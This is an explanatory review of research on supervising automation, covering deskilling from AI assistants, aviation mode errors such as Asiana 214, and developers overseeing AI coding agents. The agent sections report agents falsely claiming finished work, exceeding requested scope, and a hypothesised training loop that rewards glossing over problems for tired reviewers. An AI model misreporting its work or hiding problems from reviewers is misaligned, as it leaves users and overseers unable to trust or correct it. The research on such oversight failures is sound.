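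The two results can both be true. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors no longer have the software, which would point to a change in habits rather than a loss of skill. The studies also used different measures, and the Norwegian one did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm. The adenomas that the Polish doctors stopped finding may have been mostly small, since their detection of advanced ones did not change.

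The Norwegian design is less informative about learning. The less experienced doctors' final examinations came, on average, about 17 months after their first. After adjusting for which doctor did each examination, the researchers found almost the same detection in both sets (odds ratio 1.03), but they did not adjust this figure for differences between patients. The doctors may already have reached a plateau, or AI may have stopped them from improving. Only a comparison group of trainees without AI could have shown which.

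### Skills that people never acquire

Experiments on learning give the clearest evidence of harm because researchers can randomly assign who gets help. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested software developers who were learning Trio, a library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who used the programming language Python every week but did not know Trio. They completed two coding tasks with or without an AI assistant and then took a quiz.

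Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that those who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score of those who worked without AI, though accounts of the experiment usually call it a 17% reduction. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) gives the effect size as *d* = 0.74. At that size, the average AI user would score below about 77% of the people who worked without it. The AI users did not finish significantly faster.

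Nobody in the experiment knew Trio beforehand, so the AI users had failed to learn it rather than forgotten it. The gap was widest on debugging, the skill a person needs to check AI-written code.

Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or more, about as well as the people without AI, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners already.

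The same thing has happened in schools. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 secondary-school students, in which access to an AI tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam taken without it by 17%. A version of the tutor that guided students instead of answering for them did less harm. The paper also describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy themselves while an AI evaluated and coached them, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation.

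#### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested a skill that adults already have by giving 354 people a series of fraction problems. For the first 12, some had an AI assistant that gave the answer if they typed "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and the others solved 74% (*d* = −0.45). The AI group also skipped more of them, 20% compared with 11%.

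Part of this gap came from how the researchers chose whom to analyse. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but not those who had got their answers from the assistant. In a second experiment with 667 people, they decided whom to drop using a short test that everyone took beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% (*d* = −0.20), and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. The effect was probably real, but less than half as large as it first appeared.

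People who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers did worst, solving 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The low score partly reflects differences in skill that existed before anyone used the assistant. People who had the assistant but didn't use it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had it. Ignoring an assistant is unlikely to make someone better at fractions, so the stronger participants must have been more likely to leave it alone.

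The people with AI had missed some practice that the others got, and some of them had become less willing to make an effort, but 15 minutes is too short for anyone to forget fractions. Their pay did not depend on their answers, so they lost nothing by skipping a problem. A pilot or a plant operator has much stronger reasons to keep trying, so the experiment can't show that supervisors would give up in the same way. It does show that a change in effort can easily look like a loss of skill when researchers measure only the final score.

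### Which skills go first, and how fast

Cognitive skills appear to fade first. Pilots who had not practised for four months, and pilots who had relied on computers for years, had most trouble remembering what came next, keeping track of their position and working out which instrument to trust. Fine control becomes less precise without recent practice, but people who learned it thoroughly can still do the basic task. Bainbridge expected former experts to handle the controls like beginners and to lose the knowledge needed to diagnose faults. The evidence from pilots supports the second prediction more than the first. Nearly all the evidence comes from aviation, though, and the handling skills needed for a slow chemical process may fade sooner.

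Nobody can yet put a reliable rate on the decay, because a test at a single point in time does not show the shape of the decline. Suppose a pilot keeps 80% of a skill after four months, and let *R* be the share left after *t* months. Two simple curves pass through that point:

- If the pilot loses the same fraction every month, *R* = 0.8^(*t*/4), which leaves 51% after a year.
- If the loss slows down over time, *R* = (1 + *t*)^(−0.139), which leaves 70% after a year.

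An airline that trains its pilots once a year would want to know which curve is right. To find out, researchers would have to test each skill separately in several groups, each after a different interval.

Behaviour can change much faster. It changed within 15 minutes in the fraction experiments and within about three months in Poland, if AI caused the decline there. The Norwegian results suggest that it may also change back quickly. A learner starts failing to acquire a skill with the first task they hand over, and this doesn't reverse by itself, because they have no earlier skill to recover. A workplace may therefore keep its skills for years after experienced staff adopt a new system, while the people it hires afterwards never develop them.

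Managers are unlikely to notice the loss of skill from routine results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. They consistently scored higher with AI than they did afterwards without it. To find out what a supervisor can still do unaided, an employer has to test that person with the machine switched off.

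## How setting up and redirecting automation goes wrong

Reconfigurers do most of their work while the machine is running. Even an operator with excellent manual skills can give the machine the wrong instruction. Setting up or redirecting an automated system takes five steps, each with its own typical failure.

| Step | Typical failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Form a goal | The goal addresses the wrong problem | A ship's officers raise the steering limit to silence an alarm |
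| Translate it into settings | The settings do something else, or only part of the job | A pilot enters a new target but doesn't switch on a mode that will fly to it |
| Enter the settings | The entry has a different meaning in the current mode | A pilot wants a descent angle of 2.5 degrees and gets a descent of 2,500 feet a minute |
| Check what the machine will do | The person assumes that it will do what they meant | A pilot doesn't read the display that shows the active mode |
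| Notice when the settings no longer fit | An old setting stays in force, or the machine changes mode by itself | A crew doesn't notice that the autopilot is still holding a compass heading |

The pilot in the third example would descend four times as fast as intended, because an aircraft descending at 2.5 degrees at 140 knots loses only about 620 feet a minute. The last example comes from Korean Air Lines flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983 after it strayed into Soviet airspace. Barshi (2024) writes in *In, On, and Out of the Loop* that the pilots probably did not realise their autopilot had stayed in heading mode instead of switching to the programmed route.

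### Modes that change what a command does

A mode error happens when someone gives a command that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. In the notation of the finite automaton, the mode is part of the machine's state *s*, and λ gives the next state. Mode errors are possible whenever the same input *i* has different results in two states:

λ(*s*₁, *i*) ≠ λ(*s*₂, *i*)

An operator who thinks the machine is in mode *s*₁ when it is in *s*₂ will get the wrong result even after entering input *i* correctly. With 8 modes and 12 controls, there are up to 96 combinations of mode and control to learn.

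Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argue that advanced automation has made the problem of mode errors worse. Researchers first studied these errors in devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user told them to. A flight management system also changes mode when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, or to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft in an unsafe condition. Pilots therefore have to track what the aircraft has done since their last command to know which mode it is in.

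An Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, India, in 1990 after going into a mode called open descent, apparently without the pilot realising. In this mode the engines go to idle, the aircraft controls its speed by raising or lowering its nose, and the automation ignores any altitude limits the pilots have programmed. Pilots could activate it in three ways:

- by pulling the altitude knob after selecting a lower altitude;
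- by pulling the speed knob while the aircraft was in a mode called "expedite";
- by selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off at the previous one.

At Bangalore, the aircraft was within 200 feet of its target altitude, so selecting a lower altitude also changed the mode. The crew discovered this 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Sarter and Woods tested how well 20 airline pilots understood such systems by having them fly a simulated trip. When the pilots had to abandon a take-off, 13 did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Only four managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he was just following the procedure and did not understand what the automation was doing. Later, when the pilots had to leave an automatic approach to avoid a collision, most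 knew only one of several ways to switch off the approach mode, and 14 believed that at least one wrong method would work.

The researchers designed the flight to expose gaps in pilots' knowledge, so these figures don't show how often pilots make such mistakes at work. Most of the difficulties came up in unusual situations with little time to act, which a pilot may rarely meet. But some pilots who had mishandled the throttle could describe its settings correctly afterwards, so they would have passed a written test even though they didn't use that knowledge in flight.

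Sarter and Woods attribute these problems to pilots' mistaken ideas of how the modes work and to displays that make it hard to see what the automation is doing. Pilots with less experience of automated cockpits tended to use one familiar mode for almost everything. This gave them less to remember, but the mode was sometimes a poor choice.

### What accident records can show about mode errors

Gawron documented the 26 aircraft accidents and incidents that Endsley cited as evidence of lost awareness. Endsley found that crews were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness in 58% of the cases, had trouble getting the automation to do what they wanted in 36%, and were confused about what it was doing in 27%. Endsley also counted mode errors, in which someone accidentally selected the wrong mode or disengaged the system, in 38%. These categories overlap because some cases involved more than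 one problem, and a mode error can cause confusion or result from it.

None of these percentages is a rate. To find out how dangerous mode errors are, researchers would also need to know how often they happen on flights that end safely. If a share *q* of accidents and a share *p* of all flights include a mode error, the risk on a flight with one, relative to a flight without, is:

(*q*/*p*) / ((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

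With *q* = 0.38, if mode errors occurred on 5% of all flights, a flight with one would be about 12 times as likely to end in an accident as a flight without one. If they occurred on 38%, the risk would be the same with or without one. Gawron's set can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because it leaves out the flights on which crews caught their errors and landed normally.

### Asiana flight 214

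On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died and 49 were seriously injured. The captain flying the plane was still training on the 777. The instructor beside him was an experienced 777 captain on his first flight in that role, and a third pilot was observing. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) describes how the crew lost automatic control of their speed without knowing it.

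The crew reasonably wanted to descend faster because the aircraft was too high. The trainee selected a mode called flight level change, which he expected to reduce thrust and steepen the descent. But this mode flies the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set. Less than a minute earlier, he had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and he had apparently forgotten this, investigators explained in AeroSafety World. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb.

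The pilot responded quickly by switching off the autopilot and pulling the thrust levers back to idle. Moving the levers also put the automatic throttle into "hold" mode, in which it does not control speed. He thought it would start controlling speed again, and that in any case it would never let the aircraft get too slow. The throttle's low-speed protection did not work in hold mode.

None of the three pilots noticed the mode change, although the cockpit display marked it for ten seconds. The airline's procedures required the trainee to call out his selection of flight level change, but he did not, and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps at that moment.

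The crew then came close to correcting the mistake by accident. At Asiana, pilots making a visual approach had an informal habit of turning off both flight directors, the displays that show where to point the nose, and then turning one back on. If both had been off at once, the throttle would have gone back to controlling speed and held 137 knots. The instructor turned one off and the other on, but there was never a moment when both were off. NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the investigation, notes that the 777's manuals did not mention this way of resetting the throttle.

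At 500 feet the aircraft was at the right speed, 137 knots, but it was slowing rapidly with the engines at idle. It was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute, so it was about 25 seconds from the ground. The airline's rules required the crew to abandon the landing if the approach was not stable by this point, but they continued. The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice that the speed was too low, and the trainee took at least 24. By the time the instructor added full thrust, the aircraft was below 100 feet, flying at about 110 knots, and could no longer climb away.

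The mode error caused the speed to fall, and three pilots let it keep falling even though the weather was clear, the display showed the airspeed, and lights beside the runway showed that they were too low. The NTSB therefore included poor management of the descent, inadequate monitoring of the speed and the late decision to abandon the landing in the probable cause, along with the accidental loss of speed control. Fatigue, the complexity of the automation, and poor explanations of it by Boeing and the airline also contributed. Each captain thought it was the other's job to call off the landing.

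Some of the airline's instructors already knew that the speed protection had exceptions. One told investigators that he had warned his students about them, and that this trainee had been in the class. The airline had not changed its manuals or raised the matter with Boeing. The warning did not help the trainee during the flight. Pilots in the 1993 experiment similarly failed to use facts they could recite afterwards.

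### How people direct AI agents

People who direct AI agents also turn a goal into instructions and permissions, then review the results and correct or restart the agent. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced software developers work on their own projects with their usual agents for about 40 minutes each, and analysed 102 Reddit threads. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents.

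#### Writing instructions

A pilot has to translate a goal into one of a fixed set of commands, whereas a developer can describe the goal in ordinary language. Park and colleagues found that planning the work and instructing the machine had largely merged. One developer said, "The planning itself was the teaching." In Sheridan's account of supervision, these are separate stages.

This makes instructions easier to give but misunderstandings harder to spot. When a pilot enters a target without activating a mode, the aircraft doesn't respond, which is a clue that something is wrong. An agent will act on almost any instruction and fill the gaps with guesses. Another developer said he could see these guesses only when he reviewed the finished work.

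In the survey, developers most often stepped in because the agent was doing the wrong work. Fewer chose dangerous actions as a reason.

| Reason for stepping in | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than they had asked for | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
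| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

These are the reasons developers remember, so they leave out any misunderstanding that nobody noticed.

#### Setting permissions

In the survey, personal habit evidently had a good deal of influence on how much autonomy developers gave agents. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation, and differences between activities, such as testing and planning, for only 2%. If developers matched autonomy to the risk of the work, the type of activity should have made a large difference. The remaining 70% of the variation could include sensible adjustments within an activity, since one test may be harmless and another may run on a live customer database.

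Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Reviewing the code can't make up for approving actions without close review, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. For six of the seven types of action, developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did. The survey can't show why, but it doesn't support the idea that people automatically take more care when more is at stake.

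#### Reviewing the result

Developers find out how the agent interpreted their instructions when they review its work. In the survey, just over half said they had difficulty reviewing large changes and spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce. Agents' own reports are an unreliable substitute for review, since 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

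Many developers don't watch the agent closely while it works. Park and colleagues added a stage called "wait" to Sheridan's scheme because their participants distinguished waiting from monitoring. Some used the time to start another agent on a different task, and one said he might watch YouTube. Waiting can be sensible when a developer can undo the agent's work, because a mistake found at the end only wastes time. But it is a poor way to supervise an agent that can send money or delete the only copy of a file.

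#### Correcting and restarting

When developers find a mistake, they can explain it to the agent or fix the code themselves. In an initial sample of 30 Reddit threads, Park and colleagues marked 127 passages about giving corrective instructions and 40 about fixing the code by hand. Another 230 were about updating files that guide the agent in future tasks. These counts reflect what people discussed, not how they spent their time, but they are consistent with developers acting as reconfigurers.

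Repeated correction can cause new problems. One Reddit user described "scope drift over long sessions", in which the agent builds each new fix on its own earlier assumptions. The agent moves away from the task the developer set without being told to, much as an aircraft can change mode by itself. The aircraft displays the name of its new mode, but the developer has to infer the drift from what the agent does.

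Restarting a session clears away the accumulated assumptions, but developers can also lose useful work. Of the developers surveyed, 37% often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused, and a quarter reported losing progress when the agent's context (the text it can work from) reset unexpectedly.

Both studies have limits. Wu and colleagues relied on developers' self-reports, and those who responded may not be typical. Park and colleagues showed participants Sheridan's stages before asking them to draw their own way of working, which probably made the drawings look more like those stages.

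### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." Supervising an agent requires attention, an understanding of its work, and skill in the task. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents weakens all three, because agents produce more than people can follow and leave them less practice at the task.

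It is a position paper and reports no new measurements. Much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from chat assistants. Its description of the tedium of supervising coding agents relies partly on personal accounts, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. There is good evidence, including from the developer surveys, that an agent's work is hard to follow. The evidence that experienced people lose their skills is weaker and more mixed.

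Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. AI developers often train their systems on human feedback, so if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour smooth explanations over candid ones. The smoother explanations would then make careful review even less likely.

The loop depends on how many approvals are careless. Suppose an agent can either present a plan candidly or gloss over a problem in it, and that careful and tired reviewers approve the two versions at these rates:

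| Reviewer | Candid plan | Glossed-over plan |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 30% |
| Tired | 80% | 95% |

If *t* is the share of reviews by tired people, glossing over the problem earns more approval when:

0.95*t* + 0.3(1 − *t*) > 0.8*t* + 0.9(1 − *t*)

This is true only if *t* is greater than 0.8. Below that, training on approvals would still favour candour. The rates are invented, but they show that some careless approval is not enough to start the loop. Developers could also prevent the loop by checking approvals against other evidence, such as whether the work later turned out to be correct. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and give no case of it happening.

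Other evidence suggests that people adapt. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Those who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task were more likely to want it to pause when instructions were ambiguous (66%, compared with 40% of the others). They seem to have learned where to direct their attention. This fits usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new ones. Some developers on Reddit also read the code as the agent writes it so that they keep understanding the system.

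Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This difference is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to supervise, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

Agents seem to save people effort, as 83% of developers in the survey said that agents reduced their workload. But half of all respondents both reported a reduced workload and rated at least five of ten supervisory activities as very or extremely demanding. A developer can have less work overall and still find more of the remaining work tiring.

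None of these three papers tested whether the same people became worse at finding an agent's errors after months of supervising it. It's plausible that supervising agents makes experienced developers worse at supervising them, but this still needs to be tested. The evidence of harm is better for people who are still learning, such as the developers who scored lower on a quiz about a new programming library after using an AI assistant. Such learners may end up directing agents to do work they never learned to check.

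## What keeps people able to intervene

Bainbridge matched remedies to how fast a process can fail. When a failure does its damage within seconds and people can't predict it from earlier readings, only a reliable automatic response will help, whatever it costs. With slightly more time, people can use a response they have practised until it needs no thought, which keeps the process stable while they find out what is wrong. With several minutes, they can diagnose the fault first. If a failure would be too fast for people to handle, no reliable automatic response exists and the damage would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

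| Time before damage | What protects the process | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A few seconds, no warning | An automatic response | A fast fault in a pressurised-water reactor |
| Enough for a few practised actions | An overlearned response, then diagnosis | An airliner that loses its airspeed readings |
| Several minutes or more | Diagnosis, then action | A liquid level drifting in a distillation column |
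| Too little for a person, and no reliable automatic response | Not running the system | A test car that relies on its supervisor to brake within a second |

In Bainbridge's reactor example, an operator who had followed every reading would be no better off, because the readings would have given no warning of the fault.

The Air France 447 crew needed an overlearned response, which was to hold the usual nose angle and engine power until the correct speeds returned. Such a response extends the time budget by delaying the damage, so operators can act first and understand the failure afterward. It works only for failures that the training covered. Bainbridge therefore asked for frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and for enough knowledge of the system's failures to be sure that no category was missing. If the response takes more actions than a person can complete in the time available,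 the machine has to do some of them.

The Uber car in Tempe belongs in the last row. Its software delayed hard braking for one second, less than even an attentive driver typically needs to take over, and Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking. By Bainbridge's rule, a car configured this way should not have been on a public road.

The same machine can fail slowly or suddenly. A distillation column may drift from its normal operating conditions for 20 minutes, or one of its pipes may burst in an instant, so it needs both an operator who can diagnose the drift and a valve that closes automatically.

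### Stopping safely and failing obviously

Bainbridge recommended making shutdown automatic where it is simple and cheap, so that it doesn't have to wait for a person to react. The five-second trading pause during the 2010 flash crash was automatic, and prices steadied afterwards, though one event isn't enough to tell what would have happened without the pause.

The main drawback is needless shutdowns. If a plant shut down whenever the alarm described earlier sounded, it would shut down 102 times for each failure it prevented. That is worthwhile only if one failure would do more damage than 102 shutdowns, as an explosion probably would but a spoiled batch of product would not.

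Automatic shutdown requires a safe state to stop in, which an aircraft in flight doesn't have. People may also have to restart the process by hand, which they will rarely have practised if the system seldom stops.

Failures that stop a machine completely are easy to notice, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She thought "graceful degradation", in which performance declines gradually, was a bad quality in a computer that someone has to supervise, though engineers have often admired it. A controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so she wanted automatic systems to monitor the variables they control for unusual movements.

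Suppose a valve is normally half open, and a slow leak makes its controller open it by another 1% of its travel each minute. The liquid level stays on target for 50 minutes, until the valve is fully open. The level then starts to fall, and a level alarm would sound after that. An alarm set to sound when the valve is 60% open would give the operator 40 more minutes to find the leak.

The evidence for this remedy comes mostly from accidents, such as one in which a 747's autopilot masked an engine failure. The remedy also adds alarms, and Bainbridge warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. She also passed on a suggestion to wire the displays for the most important readings directly to the instruments and leave only the finer detail to software. Operators would then still have the main readings if the computer failed.

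### Leaving people part of the work

A person who chooses or carries out some of the actions has a reason to keep following the process. In the robotic-arm experiment, for example, volunteers who steered along a computer-drawn line coped well when the line was wrong, while those with a full autopilot did not. But Wickens calls a lower degree of automation "no free lunch", because it gives up some of the benefit when the automation works.

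Whether it is worth keeping a person in the work depends on how often the machine fails. If doing so costs $50 an hour in lost output and reduces the damage from each failure by $1 million, it pays as long as the machine fails more than once every 20,000 hours, or about 2.3 years of continuous running. With a much more reliable machine, it loses money unless failures are also much more destructive.

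If people are supposed to check a computer's individual decisions, the computer must decide at a pace and by a method they can follow, even if a different method would work better. In a study by Ephrath that Bainbridge cites, performance was worse with a computer's help than without it, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's.

Following or approving advice keeps people less involved than it seems to. Bainbridge thought that operators who follow advice respond more slowly and less smoothly than those who work out the sequence of actions themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking. Most of the Claude Code testers approved a dangerous command. They had the authority to refuse it, but little else to keep them involved.

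### Showing what the automation is doing

Wickens thinks a good display may help people after a failure without making the automation less useful beforehand. Such a display, which researchers call transparent, explains what the automation is doing and why, or clearly shows the raw data the automation is using.

Wickens describes an experiment by Fitri Trapsilawati in Singapore with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. A controller's radar shows aircraft from above, so it gives little sense of which ones are climbing towards others. Half the participants also had a display showing the traffic from the side. A computer aid recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. Its advice was perfect for several blocks of trials, but then it recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft into another's path.

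Participants' success in keeping aircraft apart dropped sharply at the first failure when they lacked the side view, but much less when they had it. With the side view, they also did slightly better while the advice was correct, and they answered more questions about the traffic correctly. Their better answers support the idea that the display worked by improving their situation awareness.

The side view showed altitudes, though, which would help anyone separate aircraft, with or without a computer's advice. The result is therefore better evidence for showing people the raw data than for explaining the automation's reasoning. The experiment also didn't include a failure of simpler automation that only assesses the situation, so it can't show whether a good display removes the disadvantage of automating decisions.

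Displays also take attention. In the joystick experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, people who could see a copy of the operator's commands said they ignored it or it distracted them. Bainbridge warned that a display designed for normal running may hide the first signs of an abnormal state. She also speculated that a display that makes everything easy to take in could leave operators knowing less about the process, because people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning.

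### Handing work back according to workload

Adaptive automation changes the division of work between person and system from minute to minute. The system estimates how busy the person is, takes over a task when the estimate is too high, and hands one back when it is too low. In principle, this prevents both overload and long idle periods in which people stop paying attention. In an early version by Chu and Rouse, the computer began making decisions when one other task was waiting if the person was controlling by hand, or when three were waiting if an autopilot was in control.

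Workload is hard to estimate. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* that heart rate, pupil size and similar signals are noisy and vary between people, and that models built on them often fail with new people or in new settings.

Operators may also want the opposite of what the designer expects. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's observation that operators let the computer assign most of the work when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. Operators also need to know which tasks the computer is handling at any moment. Otherwise, they are like a team that hasn't settled who is responsible for what. Switching from monitoring to controlling takes time, even when operators choose when to do it.

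#### The Army's test of displays and handovers

Vogl and colleagues, at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, tested two features of adaptive automation together. Twenty-four Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours, did four tasks at once on a desktop simulation. They turned off warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a drifting circle on a target and balanced fuel between tanks. Automation could do each task, but the researchers set it to perform imperfectly, scoring about 80% on three of the tasks and 85% on the fourth.

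To avoid the problem of measuring workload, the researchers calculated it from the tasks due at each moment. When this estimate rose or fell past a threshold, the handover was either voluntary or forced. In the voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest automating a task or taking one back, and the aviator decided whether to do so. In the forced handover, the system made the change itself, and the aviator could neither refuse it nor initiate one. The opaque display had only the switches, while the transparent display also had a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds. Every aviator did a ten-minute session with each of the four combinations of handover and display.

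The researchers had expected transparency to reduce workload and improve awareness, but concluded that it did the reverse. They recommended opaque displays with voluntary handovers as the default for Army aircraft, with explanations available on demand. Their published averages do not fit the first half of that advice. The table below undoes the researchers' reversal of some scores so that higher is better in every row except the last.

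| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Workload as aviators rated it (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

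By these figures, pilots with the transparent display were better at multitasking and at predicting what came next, and worse only at understanding the current situation. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly. Either the table has the wrong signs or labels, or the conclusion about transparency is partly backwards. The conclusion could easily be wrong in this way because the researchers statistically combined ten measures of workload, which shows that two conditions differ but not which is better. Until someone resolves the conflict, the study is a poor reason to hide information from pilots.

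The result for voluntary handovers is firmer. With them, understanding averaged about 0.84 rather than 0.64, and the radio score averaged 69 rather than 44. But one of the understanding questions was about which tasks the automation had been doing, which is easier to answer for someone who worked the switches. The aviators were also slightly worse at noticing basic facts when handovers were voluntary.

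Vogl and colleagues also concluded that voluntary handovers improved trust. Questionnaires showed no significant difference, so this conclusion is based mainly on where aviators looked. While the automation was managing the fuel, they spent about 13% of their looking time on the fuel display with voluntary handovers and 26% with forced ones. The researchers counted less looking as more trust, but it could equally be a sign of complacency, since the automation scored only 80%.

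The experiment included no sudden failure, so it didn't test whether the aviators could recover from one, and ten minutes is too short for skills to fade or trust to stabilize. The results support giving people a say in when control is transferred, but they don't show that people would do better in an emergency if they had one.

### Practice by hand and in simulators

People can learn what is happening from displays and handovers, but these don't restore a skill that has faded. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift. "If this suggestion is laughable", she added, the company must provide a simulator.

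The main drawback of hands-on practice at Yokkaichi would be the extra steam it used. If operators worked the valves by hand for one hour of every eight, and used as much steam as before during that hour, the program's 40% steam saving would fall to 35%. That seems a small loss for a plant that wants its newer operators to know the column, though hand control might also disturb production. Practising on a live process is harder to justify where one clumsy correction could hurt someone.

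How realistic a simulator needs to be depends on what it is used to teach. A very simple one can teach how a process generally behaves, and still pictures of a control panel can teach people to recognise some faults. Recognising faults that develop over time takes a simulator whose displays change, and only a highly realistic simulator can teach fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge proposed training general strategies, using rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee doesn't.

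In the skill studies of pilots, recent flying predicted accuracy better than total experience did, which supports the case for practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2011 meta-analysis that found simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training. Neither result shows how much practice a supervisor of a very reliable system needs.

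### A reserve of people who can check

Gan and Gan propose a way to calculate that amount for people who check work with an automated tool, such as engineers who review software changes. They define verification capacity as the ability to detect a specified kind of error when the tool is unavailable. An organisation would decide what share of those errors its staff must catch, test whether they can, and keep enough skill in reserve to last until help arrives.

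The measure comes from signal detection theory. Let *h* be the share of errors that people catch and *f* the share of sound work that they wrongly flag. Then:

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is about 1.28. Counting false alarms matters because someone who rejected everything would catch every error. If people and tools supply independent evidence, their contributions add up once *d′* is squared:

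*d′*² = what untrained people can detect + what expertise adds + what the tool adds

Suppose reviewers wrongly flag 5% of sound work, and catch 91.1% of errors with the tool but 50% without it. Their *d′*² is 8.96 with the tool and 2.71 without, so the tool adds 6.25. If untrained people would score 0.25 without the tool, the reviewers' expertise adds 2.46. To catch 90% of errors unaided, with the same rate of false flags, their expertise would have to add 8.31, about 3.4 times as much as it does now.

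The reserve must also allow for fading. If the organisation needs capacity *K* throughout an outage, a share *q* of skill survives each period, and new training takes *L* periods to help, it must start with at least:

*K* / *q*^(*L* − 1)

If people lose 10% of their skill per period and retraining takes four periods to take effect, they need to start with *K*/0.9³, or 1.37 times the required skill. Retraining them only after the tool has failed does not help with the decisions they make before the training takes effect.

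#### Why a better tool can leave a weaker reserve

When a tool catches nearly every error, extra human skill prevents few more while the tool works, so a company that minimises its expected costs will pay for less skill. Gan and Gan simulated three companies that differ only in the quality of their tool.

| Tool | Errors caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
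|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In this model, a cost-conscious company invests least in training when its automation is most successful, and the company with the best tool keeps no routine practice. Bainbridge, by contrast, suggested that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

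The company with the best tool may be making a reasonable choice, because over a long run of working periods and outages it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the company with the worst tool. Its staff's limited ability to catch errors during outages becomes a serious problem when errors cluster in those periods, or when even one missed error would be intolerable. Requiring staff to be able to catch at least half of all errors at any time would add about 15% to this company's costs and nothing to those of the other two. A quicker remedy would be for its reviewers to accept false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, which would raise the share of errors they catch at the start of an outage from 21.5% to 50.6%.

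#### What the proposal assumes

The percentages come from a model with invented costs and rates of decay, and nobody has a reliable rate for any real checking job. Gan and Gan also assume that:

- the organisation can say in advance which errors matter;
- someone notices that the tool has failed;
- errors are equally common whether or not the tool is working;
- people add evidence of their own while the tool works, and their skill partly substitutes for the tool's.

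The last assumption fails for some tools, which make expert judgement more valuable. The third is also doubtful, because a change in the system might both disable the tool and introduce new errors. The model leaves out situation awareness, so it fits a reviewer who can start each case fresh better than a pilot who takes over mid-flight.

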